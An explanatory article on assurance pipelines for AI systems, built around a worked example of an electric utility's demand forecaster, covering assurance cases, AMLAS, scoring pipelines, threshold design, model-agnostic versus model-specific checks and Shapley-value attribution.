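# Assurance pipelines for AI systems: model-agnostic and model-specific checks

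## What assuring an AI system means

AI assurance is the process of gathering and judging evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements in its intended use. For example, an electric utility must decide every morning how much generation to schedule for the next day. If it schedules too little, it has to buy power at short notice or cut customers off. Scheduling too much means paying for plants that sit idle. A vendor offers the utility a trained model that forecasts hourly demand, and the vendor reports that it beats the staff's current method. The utility has to decide whether to rely on the model, and on what evidence.

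### The model and the system around it

A model in this sense is a function that takes inputs (the temperature expected tomorrow, the hour, the day of the week, recent demand) and returns a demand forecast, say 1,240 megawatts at 6 p.m. A training program, rather than a person, produces the function by fitting it to training data, in this case several years of the utility's hourly records of the inputs and the demand that followed.

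Training adjusts different things in different kinds of model. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is it above 30 degrees? is it a working day?) that ends in a number, and training chooses the questions and the numbers. A neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple fixed function, and repeats this over several layers. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each chosen to reduce the error on the training data. An engineer can read a small tree from top to bottom. The engineer can also read a network's million weights, but would learn almost nothing from them about what the network will forecast for a hot Sunday.

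A low error on the training data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well, because a flexible enough model can reproduce past data without learning anything that applies to new days. Developers therefore set aside part of the records as a test set and measure the error on hours not used in training. If the model forecasts 1,030 megawatts and customers use 1,000, the error for that hour is 3 percent. Averaging the hourly errors over a held-out year gives a single figure for the model, which describes its performance in that year only.

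The utility will run the model as part of a system that also includes a weather feed, the software that moves the data, the operators who read the forecasts, and any safeguards that apply when a forecast looks wrong. If the weather supplier switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit without notice, the forecasts will be nonsense even though the model still computes the same function as when it was tested. For this reason, *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) places the evaluation of outcomes at the level of the system, where someone takes the decision or action. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly notes that components that work well in one evaluation may perform differently once people and organizations interact with them in other ways.

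### Verification, validation, testing and audit

The terms used in this work have never quite settled, but the core distinction between verification and validation is old and fairly stable. Lydiard, in an early review of methods for checking knowledge-based systems, complained of "much confusion" between verification, validation and evaluation. In August 2026 the US agency NIST was still asking for comments on how to define such terms, in its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Rushby's *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988), a report for NASA, describes verification as determining whether each level of specification, and finally the code, implements the level above it. It describes validation as showing directly that the delivered program satisfies what its users originally required. NIST keeps this division and adds that validation, unlike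 verification, requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organization that owns the system.

A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the utility's specification requires hourly forecasts by 10 a.m. with an average error of at most 3 percent on a held-out year. The vendor delivers on time with an average error of 2.6 percent, so the system passes verification. But the operators set their reserves by the peak hour on the hottest days, and on the ten hottest days of that year the model underestimated the peak by 9 percent, so the system fails validation. The fault is in the specification, which limits average error but not error at the peak, so further checking against it would never have found the problem.

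Testing is one way to find such things out. NIST treats it as one method of evaluation among many: a strictly specified, repeatable procedure for measuring some characteristic, such as running the forecast on 365 held-out days and counting the large errors. Batarseh and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include both verification and validation. The narrower use is handier because it leaves room for evidence that doesn't come from tests. An interview with the night-shift operators can show that they ignore the forecast whenever it disagrees with their own, and a mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried.

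Audit and assurance both came to AI from accounting. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) starts from the accounting usage, in which an audit checks a firm's statements and records against the activities they describe, while assurance also examines how the firm produces those records. Applied to AI, an audit mostly looks at outcomes after deployment and establishes where a system breaks a rule. Assurance looks at outcomes and the process behind them, begins during development, and includes working with the people involved to fix problems. An auditor at the utility might report that last year's forecasts were persistently low for one district. An assurance team would also ask who chose the training years, why that district's meters had gaps, and whether it was anyone's job to notice. The paper treats an audit as one large element of assurance. Kim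 and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the whole activity. They prefer "assurance" partly for its tone, because they want something proactive and possibly voluntary, and "audit" suggests compliance and punishment.

Assurance also includes communicating results to the people who rely on them. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating, and says it requires common technical standards so that these people can trust the results: "without standards we have advice, not assurance." The utility's board, regulator and insurer may all have to act on findings that none of them could reproduce.

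### A process or a probability

In their 2021 survey, Batarseh and colleagues define AI assurance as a process that runs through every stage of the engineering lifecycle and ensures that a system's outcomes are valid, verified, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical and fair, among other things. Batarseh's A3 Lab at Virginia Tech adds robustness and resilience against adversaries to the definition. Most other bodies also call assurance a process. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, defines it as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life.

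Freeman and Batarseh instead define assurance as the probability that a system built on AI "functions only as intended" and has no vulnerabilities at any point in its life. Their definition appears in a box accompanying *CCI Researchers Building Trust in AI*, an article from the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, a research network in Virginia. This probability is a fact about the system and its surroundings, whether or not anyone has measured it.

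Suppose the utility's engineers check the meter records for gaps, log every version of the model, measure the error on the held-out year, let the operators try the forecasts for two months, write an explanation that a layman can follow, and have a manager sign each stage. The utility could complete all these steps and still not know how likely the system is to get through the next twelve months without once forecasting more than 10 percent below the peak. That probability depends on how often extreme days will come and what the model does on them, and the held-out year may have contained only four. A second utility could compile identical records, with the same average error and the same signatures, for a model that fails on such days far more often.

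Conversely, an old, undocumented forecasting program may have twenty years of logs that could support a decent estimate of its failure rate, as long as conditions stay the same. In *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance*, Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh (2021) warn that the data, the algorithm and the context can all change over time and affect how accurate the outcomes are.

Read strictly, the process definition excludes any process that leaves the system unreliable, because it contains the word "ensuring". But then nobody could tell from the file whether assurance had taken place, and the definition gives no threshold, period or operating conditions for deciding. The second sentence of the box in the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative article tries to connect process with the probability of correct function by attributing high levels of assurance to planned activities at all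 stages of the lifecycle. The claim that good process makes correct function highly probable is empirical. It is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Kim and colleagues, whose framework scores both process and outcomes, say they do not establish a causal relationship between the two. They take the connection as a widely accepted premise and note that a rigorous test would need long-running studies across many domains.

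Confusion is less likely if "assurance" refers only to the process and "reliability" refers to the probability, always for a stated period and stated operating conditions. The utility can then ask how much, if anything, it has learned about reliability from its assurance work.

### From expert systems to learned models

The problem is older than today's models. In the 1980s most of the systems were expert systems, which apply rules drawn from the knowledge of human specialists. Rushby quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who objected that rules derived from studying people turn out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and that developers who add a new rule for every case the old ones miss end up with a program they poorly understand. Another NASA paper, *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, called the lack of well-defined checking methods a major stumbling block,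 but attributed it to the way people built the systems and said that properly documented requirements would make verification possible. According to the 2021 survey, which covers work from 1985 onward, rule-based systems dominated the assurance literature until the early 1990s, and methods for data-driven models multiplied from the 2000s. Engineers can search written rules for contradictions, but a learned model takes its behavior from data. Batarseh and colleagues therefore treat the data as something to assure in its own right, since bias can enter during collection, cleaning or modeling.

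In their survey, they also examined whether one generic method could serve every kind of AI and every field of use. They scored more than 200 papers on ten yes-or-no criteria, concluded that the best methods, those with eight points or more, were specific to one subarea of AI and one goal, and advised designing new methods that way. The scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Papers get two of the ten points if their authors declare success, one for focusing on the inner workings of AI systems, and another if their methods generalize to other deployments. None of the points depends on how many real faults a method caught. The survey's table also classifies one of the two papers with full marks as "generic". The question stayed open, and it underlies the division between checks that need only a model's inputs and outputs and checks that use its internals.

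### Claim, evidence and argument

Whichever checks are run, someone has to explain how the results support a decision, usually in an assurance case, a structured document with three parts. The claim is what is supposed to be true of the system. The evidence is the test results, records, proofs and observations. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

"The forecasts are accurate" is too vague to serve as a claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that the top-level claim identify the versions of the system and the model, the conditions of use, who holds what authority, and how much risk is acceptable. The utility might write a claim specific enough for evidence to disprove: version 3.2 of the system, using its current weather feed and with an operator free to override it, will forecast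 the city network's daily peak to within 5 percent on at least 98 percent of days over the next year.

A claim that broad usually needs to be split into narrower ones. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) does this for a digital twin (a running computer replica) of UK airspace. It supports a broad goal with narrower claims about particular properties, each with its own evidence, and records the team's assumptions alongside them. For the utility, one narrower claim would concern the model's error on hot days, another the weather feed, and a third the operators' use of the override.

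The assumptions deserve as much attention as the evidence. The held-out test supports the claim about next year only if next year's customers behave roughly like those in the test. If a large factory joins the network in March, the test result will still be correct, but it will no longer support the claim. Pieces of evidence that are listed separately can also share a source of error. The held-out test and the two-month trial may both use temperatures from the same supplier, and if those temperatures are two degrees too low, the same error affects both results. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for such dependence.

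The argument is the hardest part to write for a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the classical approach to high-risk computer systems demands near-complete understanding of how the critical components behave, which lets engineers argue from a modest number of tests to untested cases. They consider such understanding infeasible for AI and machine learning, and prefer to reduce the trust that the system places in its learned parts. The utility could, for instance, add a rule that sends any forecast more than 15 percent away from last week's demand to an operator before it reaches the schedule. Engineers can understand that rule completely, and they then have to defend only the smaller claim that a badly wrong forecast won't reach the schedule without an operator seeing it. The rule will also stop correct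 forecasts on the first day of a heat wave, when demand really jumps and the operator has the least to compare the forecast with.

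## How an assurance pipeline is built

An assurance pipeline is a repeatable, ordered set of checks that a team uses to collect the several kinds of evidence in an assurance case. The results determine whether an organization releases a system, keeps it in use, changes it or withdraws it. The order matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. For example, an error rate means little if nobody has looked at the records used to calculate it.

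Organizations divide the work differently. *AI Assurance*, a MITRE paper (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), uses four steps: discover what needs assuring, rank the risks, evaluate them and manage them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Defense Department, has three phases, in which a program prepares for assurance, establishes it and maintains it. The seven stages below cover much the same work in smaller steps. The last column shows one sensible way to assign the signatures at the electric utility buying a demand forecaster, and other organizations would assign them differently.

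| Stage | Input | Output | Who signs it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and thresholds | Intended use, cost of errors, existing policies | Testable requirements, each with a pass mark | Head of system operations |
| Data checks | Training and test records, with their origin | An accepted dataset and a list of its gaps | Head of metering |
| Model checks | One fixed version of the model, accepted test data | A result for each requirement | Test lead from outside the project |
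| System checks | The model with its weather feed, software and operators | Results of fault tests and a trial | Control-room manager |
| Release decision | All results and open problems | Release, conditional release or refusal | Chief operating officer |
| Monitoring | Live forecasts, actual demand, overrides, incident reports | A running record and alarms | Control-room manager |
| Re-assessment | An alarm, a planned change or an expiry date | A renewed, changed or withdrawn release | Chief operating officer |

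Robbins and colleagues keep all of this in one document, the assurance plan, which stays in use throughout the system's life. It lists the checks, the time and staff for each, who carries them out and who approves the results. It also contains the risk assessment and the procedures for changes, incidents and monitoring. Every requirement in it must be testable.

### The demand forecaster, stage by stage

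The utility's figures are illustrative, but its way of setting thresholds is realistic. On hot days it keeps 80 megawatts of plant on standby. Against a peak of 1,300 megawatts, that covers an underestimate of about 6 percent, so the utility sets the limit for hot days at 6 percent. The head of system operations keeps the old limit of 3 percent on the average error. She also requires the forecast of the daily peak to be within 5 percent on at least 98 percent of days, which allows seven misses a year.

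The training data cover five years, or about 43,800 hours, of which 438 are missing. The utility requires 98 percent completeness, so the dataset passes. However, 120 of the missing hours fall on hot afternoons, when some meters lost their connection, and the five years contained only 300 such hours. *AI Assurance using Causal Inference* (2021) recommends checking input data for both completeness and importance to the task. Checking importance would have prompted someone to count the hot afternoons separately. Buyers cannot always check the training data. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) points out that organizations also want to assess finished models without knowing how the developers built them. A utility in that position can inspect its own test records but has to rely more on the model checks.

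The test lead now runs version 3.1 on the held-out year. Its average error is 2.6 percent, which passes. It misses the peak by more than 5 percent only on the ten hottest days, but that leaves 355 successful days out of 365, or 97.3 percent, which is too few to pass. On those ten days the model underestimates the peak by 9 percent. At a peak of 1,300 megawatts, that is 117 megawatts, 37 more than the standby plant can supply. The vendor traces the fault to the missing afternoon readings, recovers them from substation logs and trains version 3.2.

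The utility can't fairly test version 3.2 on the same year of records, because the vendor knows which days went wrong and may have adjusted the model to them. It needs a second year that the vendor has never seen. On that year, version 3.2 has an average error of 2.8 percent, slightly worse than before, but it passes because it misses only five days and never underestimates a hot day's peak by more than 5.5 percent. Each retest like this needs another unseen year, so a utility with short records would soon run out.

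Robbins and colleagues advise testing the components one by one, together, with users and in real operation for the system checks. The engineers send temperatures in Fahrenheit, so that 35°C arrives as 95, and confirm that the forecast goes to an operator. They cut the weather feed at 9 a.m., discover that the software reuses yesterday's temperatures without a warning, and fix the fault. In a two-month trial, the operators override the forecast on 12 of 61 days, but the model's forecast is closer to actual demand on 9 of those 12, so better operator training would improve the schedule more than a better model would.

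After a system passes its tests, people still have to decide whether to release it. Kapusta and colleagues count a system as "assured" only once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. The chief operating officer notices that the trial ran in April and May and included no hot days, so she releases version 3.2 on condition that the utility keeps an extra 40 megawatts on standby when the temperature is above 32 degrees during the first summer.

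After release, the control room counts misses, and three in any 30 days raise an alarm. A forecaster that only just met its requirement would average 0.6 misses in 30 days and, if misses were independent, would set off a false alarm in about 2 percent of such periods. Misses aren't quite independent, since hot days come in runs. A known change also triggers re-assessment. For example, a new factory that draws 60 megawatts adds almost 5 percent to a peak of 1,240 megawatts, which will use up nearly all the tolerance of a model that has no record of the factory. Robbins and colleagues want the plan to specify in advance which changes require a new round of assurance, so the utility can start when the factory applies for its connection. The utility repeats the data and model checks, but the fault tests on the weather feed remain valid.

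### Two automated scoring pipelines

People have to read and argue about results at almost every stage of the forecaster's pipeline. Sikder, Batarseh and colleagues (2022) tried to automate more of the work in *Model-Agnostic Scoring Methods for Artificial Intelligence Assurance*. They designed two pipelines for any kind of model in any field that each produce scores for goals such as explainability, safety and security. Batarseh's survey a year earlier had instead advised designing methods for one subarea of AI and one goal.

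The Adversarial Logging Scoring Pipeline (ALSP) is a parallel process that logs and scores a model's actions to detect adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that someone has altered to make the model go wrong. It also checks the training data and optimizes the model with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

In a simple example game, a utility can choose model A or model B, and an attacker can falsify either the temperatures or the recent demand figures. With false temperatures, A's error is 4 percent and B's is 6 percent. With false demand figures, A's error is 10 percent and B's is 7 percent. The attacker causes a larger error by falsifying the demand figures whichever model is used, so the utility does better with B. These choices, which produce an error of 7 percent, are an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.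 Model A might still be more accurate on honest data. The paper's abstract does not specify ALSP's players or payoffs, so this example shows only the general technique.

Users guide the Requirements Feedback Scoring Pipeline (RFSP), which works in sequence. It combines their input with statistical measures to score subjective goals such as ethical AI, and uses a Bayesian method to find the best hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. Trying every combination would take too long, so a Bayesian search trains a few models, uses the results to estimate how well each untried setting will do and how uncertain that estimate is, and tries a promising one next. For example, if networks with two and ten layers have errors of 3.4 and 3.1 percent, the search might try seven layers, then revise its estimates.

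Sikder and colleagues tested the pipelines on several cases, including a water distribution network and a telecommunications network. Each pipeline has three algorithms, but the abstract doesn't describe them or report any scores. It also mentions no comparison between scores and later failures. A buyer would most need that comparison, because without it nobody can tell whether systems with a safety score of 0.9 fail less often than systems with 0.7. Sikder's later dissertation on water and agricultural systems, *AI Methods for Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), reports better anomaly detection using real and synthetic data, but its abstract mentions neither pipeline.

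"Model-agnostic" in this paper means that the pipelines do not depend on one type of algorithm. They still need more than query access, because nobody can tune hyperparameters or check training data from outside. The pipelines also both improve the model and score it. If the same data are used for both, the scores will be too high, which is why version 3.2 of the forecaster needed a fresh year of data.

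### Safety cases and AMLAS

A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The aviation and car industries have long relied on such structured arguments. A safety case takes more work to read than a score, but a reader can find the step that seems wrong and dispute it.

It also forces specialists to connect their findings. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two separate reviews. The security team looks for familiar software weaknesses and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, but neither considers that a doctored sensor input could make the robot move dangerously. An argument for the claim "the robot will not injure anyone" would reveal this gap.

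In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for assuring learned components. It starts from the safety requirements that engineers have already set for the whole system and has six stages. Each stage produces evidence and a part of the argument, and AMLAS supplies a template for that part.

For the forecaster, the scoping stage would establish that the system needs forecasts that never fall short by more than the standby plant can cover. The requirements stage turns this into a measurable requirement, such as a limit of 6 percent on underestimates above 32 degrees, even when the temperature readings are off by one degree. In the data stage, the team argues that its records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and sets aside verification data that the developers do not see. In the model-learning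 stage, the developers record why they chose this type of model and these settings. In the verification stage, testers use the withheld data to check the model against the requirements. The deployment stage covers how the model is integrated into the system and what happens when it makes errors in use.

The missing hot afternoons would have been a problem in the data stage, where the team would have had to justify its claim that the data were complete and balanced for the conditions in the requirement. Checking the data against those specific conditions is the method's main advantage over a general completeness threshold. AMLAS is limited in scope because it takes the system's safety requirements from a wider safety process. If that process overlooks a hazard, even a flawless argument about the model can leave it out. A team can also fill in every template with weak evidence, so the result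 depends on a critical reviewer.

### Assertions that software can check

Safety cases are documents that people write slowly, but software teams may release new versions every week or every day. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Zhao argues that a manual case cannot keep up and proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which builds the case automatically as the system changes.

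Its basic unit is a formal safety assertion, a record with six fields: the property, the metric, the value, the evidence, the context and a plain description. One of Zhao's examples gives an image classifier a robustness value of 0.85, measured as accuracy under a particular attack, and names the model architecture and dataset. The evidence field contains a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file. If anyone alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the assertion no longer applies. An assertion for the forecaster could record that version 3.2 came within 5 percent of the peak on 98.6 percent of test days, and list the current weather supplier under context.

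Formal rules then combine the assertions. Propagation carries a property through a change. Zhao's worked case is a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The rule weights each accuracy by the number of documents:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

Aggregation combines the properties of parallel components. Dependency makes one assertion conditional on others. For example, the chatbot counts as "truthful" only if its data have a certificate of accuracy and its search component finds the right material often enough. Similarly, a performance result is valid only if the training run finished properly. Before each release, a program compares the assertions with a written policy and returns a go or no-go decision. It rechecks only the parts that a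 change affects, which keeps the delay small.

The arithmetic is correct, but the rules rely on assumptions about the world. The value of 0.92 is the average accuracy across the documents, but if half of the users' questions concern the new material, the average accuracy behind the answers is 0.875. The aggregation example is more doubtful. Zhao combines two models with robustness of 0.8 and 0.6 into a voting ensemble and, as a conservative rule, assigns it the lower value. If both figures come from the same test images and a disagreement between the models counts as a failure, the ensemble succeeds only where both models do. Its robustness is then between 0.4 and 0.6, so the value Zhao assigns is the highest possible.

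According to the abstract, the framework blocks non-compliant deployments, but in the worked case it enforces the policy after release. Monitoring shows that the chatbot's factual error rate has risen from 2 to 5 percent in a sample of 1,000 answers. The policy requires an alert above 3 percent and a return to the previous version above 4, so the system rolls back. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 3.7 percent, which would justify the alert but not the rollback. Zhao does suggest adding confidence intervals to the values. The rollback is also unlikely to fix the errors, because Zhao attributes them to questions about topics that the document collection covers poorly, and an older version is unlikely to cover those topics better.

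Zhao accepts that some properties are hard to measure, and proposes signed expert reviews that a policy can require alongside the automatic results. All the numbers are illustrative. They show that the bookkeeping works, but not whether a company using the framework would release fewer faulty systems.

### A third-party process

Kim and colleagues rely much more on interviews and judgment. Their process is for assurance professionals from outside the organization that builds or runs the system, and it has four components. A responsibility matrix records how responsible each group (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) was at each stage of development. An interview protocol provides questions for each group. Assessors then use a maturity matrix to rate many aspects of the system as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, once for the process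 and once for the outcome. Finally, they use a report template to give the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which means that they did not get enough access to judge.

The matrix is stricter than a checklist because it rates each aspect on both process and outcome. One aspect is whether the system suits the organization's existing work. A team could receive a top rating for process by studying current practice thoroughly and winning everyone's approval, but the outcome would still be rated "lagging" if staff were better off with the old method.

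Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems. One was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents to speed up later processing. They interviewed four employees and found that pressure from above had driven the project more than evidence that it would work. One employee described "aggressiveness of [the] business to show that they're doing something" in AI. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users at the start, and the designer concluded that the team had been "building something that no one was asking for." Users responded badly to the tool in testing, and the firm had abandoned the project without deploying it by the time the assessors arrived.

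The other system was meant to improve how a public agency allocates housing assistance, and was still in testing. Three of the seven interviewees were end-users. One end-user wanted to know the model's downstream effects but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, so some knowledge was lost when people left. The same end-user struggled to recall work from long before, and doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions at all. Neither pilot included anyone from the affected communities, though the framework gives them a role.

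These findings are useful, particularly since an error rate would have revealed none of them, but they are a limited test of the method. The first case helped shape the maturity matrix, so it can't count as an independent trial. The assessors did not collect the data, performance figures or documentation needed for the outcome ratings in either case. The paper's main text gives neither system an overall grade. Kim and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and say that a real test of effectiveness would require a randomized study over several years.

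The researchers also interviewed six experts, found through their own contacts and referrals: three from large financial services companies, two lawyers from the car industry and the director of a nonprofit. They gave each expert a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Most found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. One valued it for promoting "a mutual understanding of what good looks like." Another found it too high-level. A third thought it less suited to general-purpose AI and warned that mistakes in applying it could be "quite severe". One of the lawyers could not imagine any organization they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business and the system better.

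That last objection may matter most in practice. Kim and colleagues respond that assurance could cost less if it came early, and they recommend concentrating on the stage where an organization decides whether to build the system. For the document tool, a few interviews with its intended users would have been enough. A system like the forecaster still needs the later stages, because its fault on hot days appeared only when someone tested a trained model.

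### One score or several thresholds

Buyers comparing several products often want a single number. In 2019, AIwire's *Attacking the AI Trust Gap* reported on "FICO-like" risk scoring for machine learning, named after the credit score that American lenders use. Such a number is usually a weighted average, and a small example shows the problem with this method. In the example, the safety figure is the percentage of 20 deliberate faults, such as a failed weather feed, that each system handled or reported.

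| Property | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 80 | 98 |
| Explainability | 0.2 | 80 | 94 |
| Safety | 0.4 | 80 | 55 |
| Weighted average | | 80 | 80 |

System A handled 16 of the faults and system B handled 11. The two systems have the same average score, but if the utility requires at least 70 on safety, B is unfit for use.

Even with a large weight for safety, a system can pass with a low safety score. Suppose the pass mark is 80, safety has weight *w*, and a system scores 100 on everything else. It passes with any safety score of at least 100 − 20/*w*. With a weight of 0.4, that minimum is 50. With a weight of 0.2, it is zero, so a system that mishandles every fault can pass. To guarantee a safety score of 70, the weight would have to be at least two thirds, which leaves at most a third for all the other properties combined.

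Defenders of scoring reply that the alternative is often intuition. In a blog post on a scorecard for explainability, Shostack + Friends argue that teams can compare systems objectively if they apply the same criteria to all of them, and that the required level can differ between, for example, a medical system and a content recommender. MITRE offers buyers a scoring method, ARCCS, for similar reasons, to organize the evidence about a product and make assessments more consistent. This is a good argument for scoring, because a utility with six bids won't read six long safety cases with equal care. But the comparison depends on using the same criteria for every system, which is possible while keeping the scores separate, and the explainability scorecard itself covers only one property.

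Several existing designs keep them separate. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*, on a credit-risk model, is organized around 11 principles. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* arranges measurements in a tree with a summary at each branching point, so a reader can trace each summary back to the measurements beneath it. An illustration in the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* includes two solutions with identical scores for performance and generalization, but only one has safeguards for uncertainty and changing data. A buyer who looked only at performance would have no reason to prefer the solution with safeguards.

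The remedy is to set a minimum for each property that matters and use averages only to rank the systems that meet every minimum. Zhao's policies work this way because they join their conditions with "and", so a system must meet all of them. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a related method for monitoring chatbots, in which a language model scores each answer on every criterion and separately flags critical violations. The flag is only as reliable as the model that raises it, and the paper does not use this fast version of its pipeline to measure validity.

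Minimums have a drawback too, because a good system can miss one through bad luck in testing. If it has a 5 percent chance of missing each of ten thresholds, and the tests are independent, it has a 40 percent chance of missing at least one. Small tests make wrong results more likely. If a system must handle at least 14 of 20 faults to pass, one that handles 80 percent in the long run would fail about 9 percent of the time, and one that handles only 60 percent would pass a quarter of the time. With 200 faults and a threshold of 140, each of these errors would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

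## What separates model-agnostic from model-specific checks

Measuring the average error of a utility's demand forecaster is a model-agnostic check because the result depends only on the forecasts. If the error is 2.8 percent, any other model that made the same forecasts would get the same figure. An engineer who rejects a decision tree because it has more than 50 splits is applying a model-specific check to how the model is built, and might accept a smaller tree with identical forecasts.

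A check is model-agnostic if its verdict cannot change when the model is replaced with another that returns the same output for every possible input. If some such replacement can change the verdict, the check is model-specific. For models that answer partly at random, such as chatbots, "the same output" means the same probability for each possible answer.

The idea comes from work on attribution methods, which divide a prediction among the input features. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require a method to give identical attributions for any two networks whose outputs always agree, a property they call implementation invariance. They require this because training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point, and the attributions should not depend on which weights it reaches.

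A method that reads a network's internals can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another by 3 and then by 2. Both compute 6*x*, but a method that reads only the first layer gets 2 from one network and 3 from the other. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) criticizes a published method of finding feature interactions for this fault. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same fault in DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two popular methods that pass credit backward through a network layer by layer.

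The distinction can also be stated mathematically. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, describe an explanation as a statistic of a function. It takes the function *f*, a distribution of inputs and perhaps one particular input, and returns a few numbers. Average error also fits this description. They note that many methods for deep networks also depend on the weights, and that many sets of weights can express the same *f*.

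### Access, domain and timing

The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific checks is separate from access, meaning what the checker may see, though people often confuse the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes three levels of access from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers records about a model and can accompany any of the other three.

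| Access | What the checker may see | Example with the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the checker sends | Send in a hot Sunday and read the forecast |
| Grey-box | Logs and configuration as well | Look up which settings produced last Sunday's forecast |
| White-box | Weights and internal values as well | Follow a forecast through the tree or the network |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code and training records | Find that 120 hot afternoons are missing from the training data |

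The boundaries between white-, grey- and black-box access vary from paper to paper. Casper and colleagues count access to some internal values, such as inner neuron activations, as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and configuration without the weights, and places training data under white-box access. An assurance report is therefore clearer if it lists the items the checker saw.

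Access limits which checks are possible, but the checker still chooses among them. The vendor's own engineers have white-box access, but if they only run the model on a held-out year of data, they have run only a model-agnostic check. An outsider with black-box access would get the same result from the same data. A "white-box audit" may thus contain nothing that needed the weights, which is a good reason to ask auditors, as Casper and colleagues do, to disclose their methods as well as their access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) conflates the level of access with the type of check when it calls black-box audits "model agnostic" because they do not examine the model's internals.

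Response time is an exception to the rule that checks made without looking inside a model pass the replacement test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list timing among the things an investigator can observe with black-box access, but two models with identical outputs can take different times to produce them, so a limit on response time fails the test.

Whether a check is model-agnostic also doesn't depend on the field where it is used. The utility's limit of 6 percent on hot-day underestimates makes sense only for electricity demand, but it is model-agnostic because it applies to any forecaster. A search for neurons that never activate works on networks in both medicine and power, but it is model-specific because a rewritten network with the same outputs may have no such neurons. Timing in the lifecycle doesn't decide the question either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan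 and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats lifecycle and access as separate dimensions of an audit. The held-out test before release and the control room's count of misses afterward are the same kind of check, and engineers can record a network's internal values at either time.

### Dividing a forecast between heat and weekday

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint effort among players, show how the two kinds of check can diverge on a single quantity. Suppose a small decision tree forecasts demand from two features:

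| | Weekend | Weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 100 | 100 |
| Hot | 120 | 130 |

The utility wants to know why the forecast for a hot weekday is 30 megawatts above the forecast for a cold weekend. Changing the temperature first adds 20, and then changing the day adds 10. Changing the day first adds nothing, and then changing the temperature adds 30. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all such orders, so heat gets (20 + 30)/2 = 25 and weekday gets (10 + 0)/2 = 5. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

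φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the forecast when only the features in S have their actual values.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to predictions, and KernelSHAP, which estimates them for any model using only queries. KernelSHAP switches features between their baseline and actual values, records the predictions, and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the attributions. A query with *k* of the *n* features switched on gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*. Suppose a model has two features, with attributions *h* and *w*, and its prediction rises by 20 when only the first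 is switched on, by 0 when only the second is, and by 30 when both are. Each single-feature query has a weight of ½. The queries with neither or both features switched on have infinite weight, so *h* + *w* must equal exactly 30. Under that constraint, the fit minimizes ½(20 − h)² + ½(0 − w)², which gives the Shapley values h = 25 and w = 5.

Four queries were enough here, but the number doubles with each added feature. A forecasting model with 20 features has 1,048,576 combinations, and averaging each one over 100 background records would take about 105 million queries for one forecast. In practice, KernelSHAP samples the combinations, so its results vary a little from run to run.

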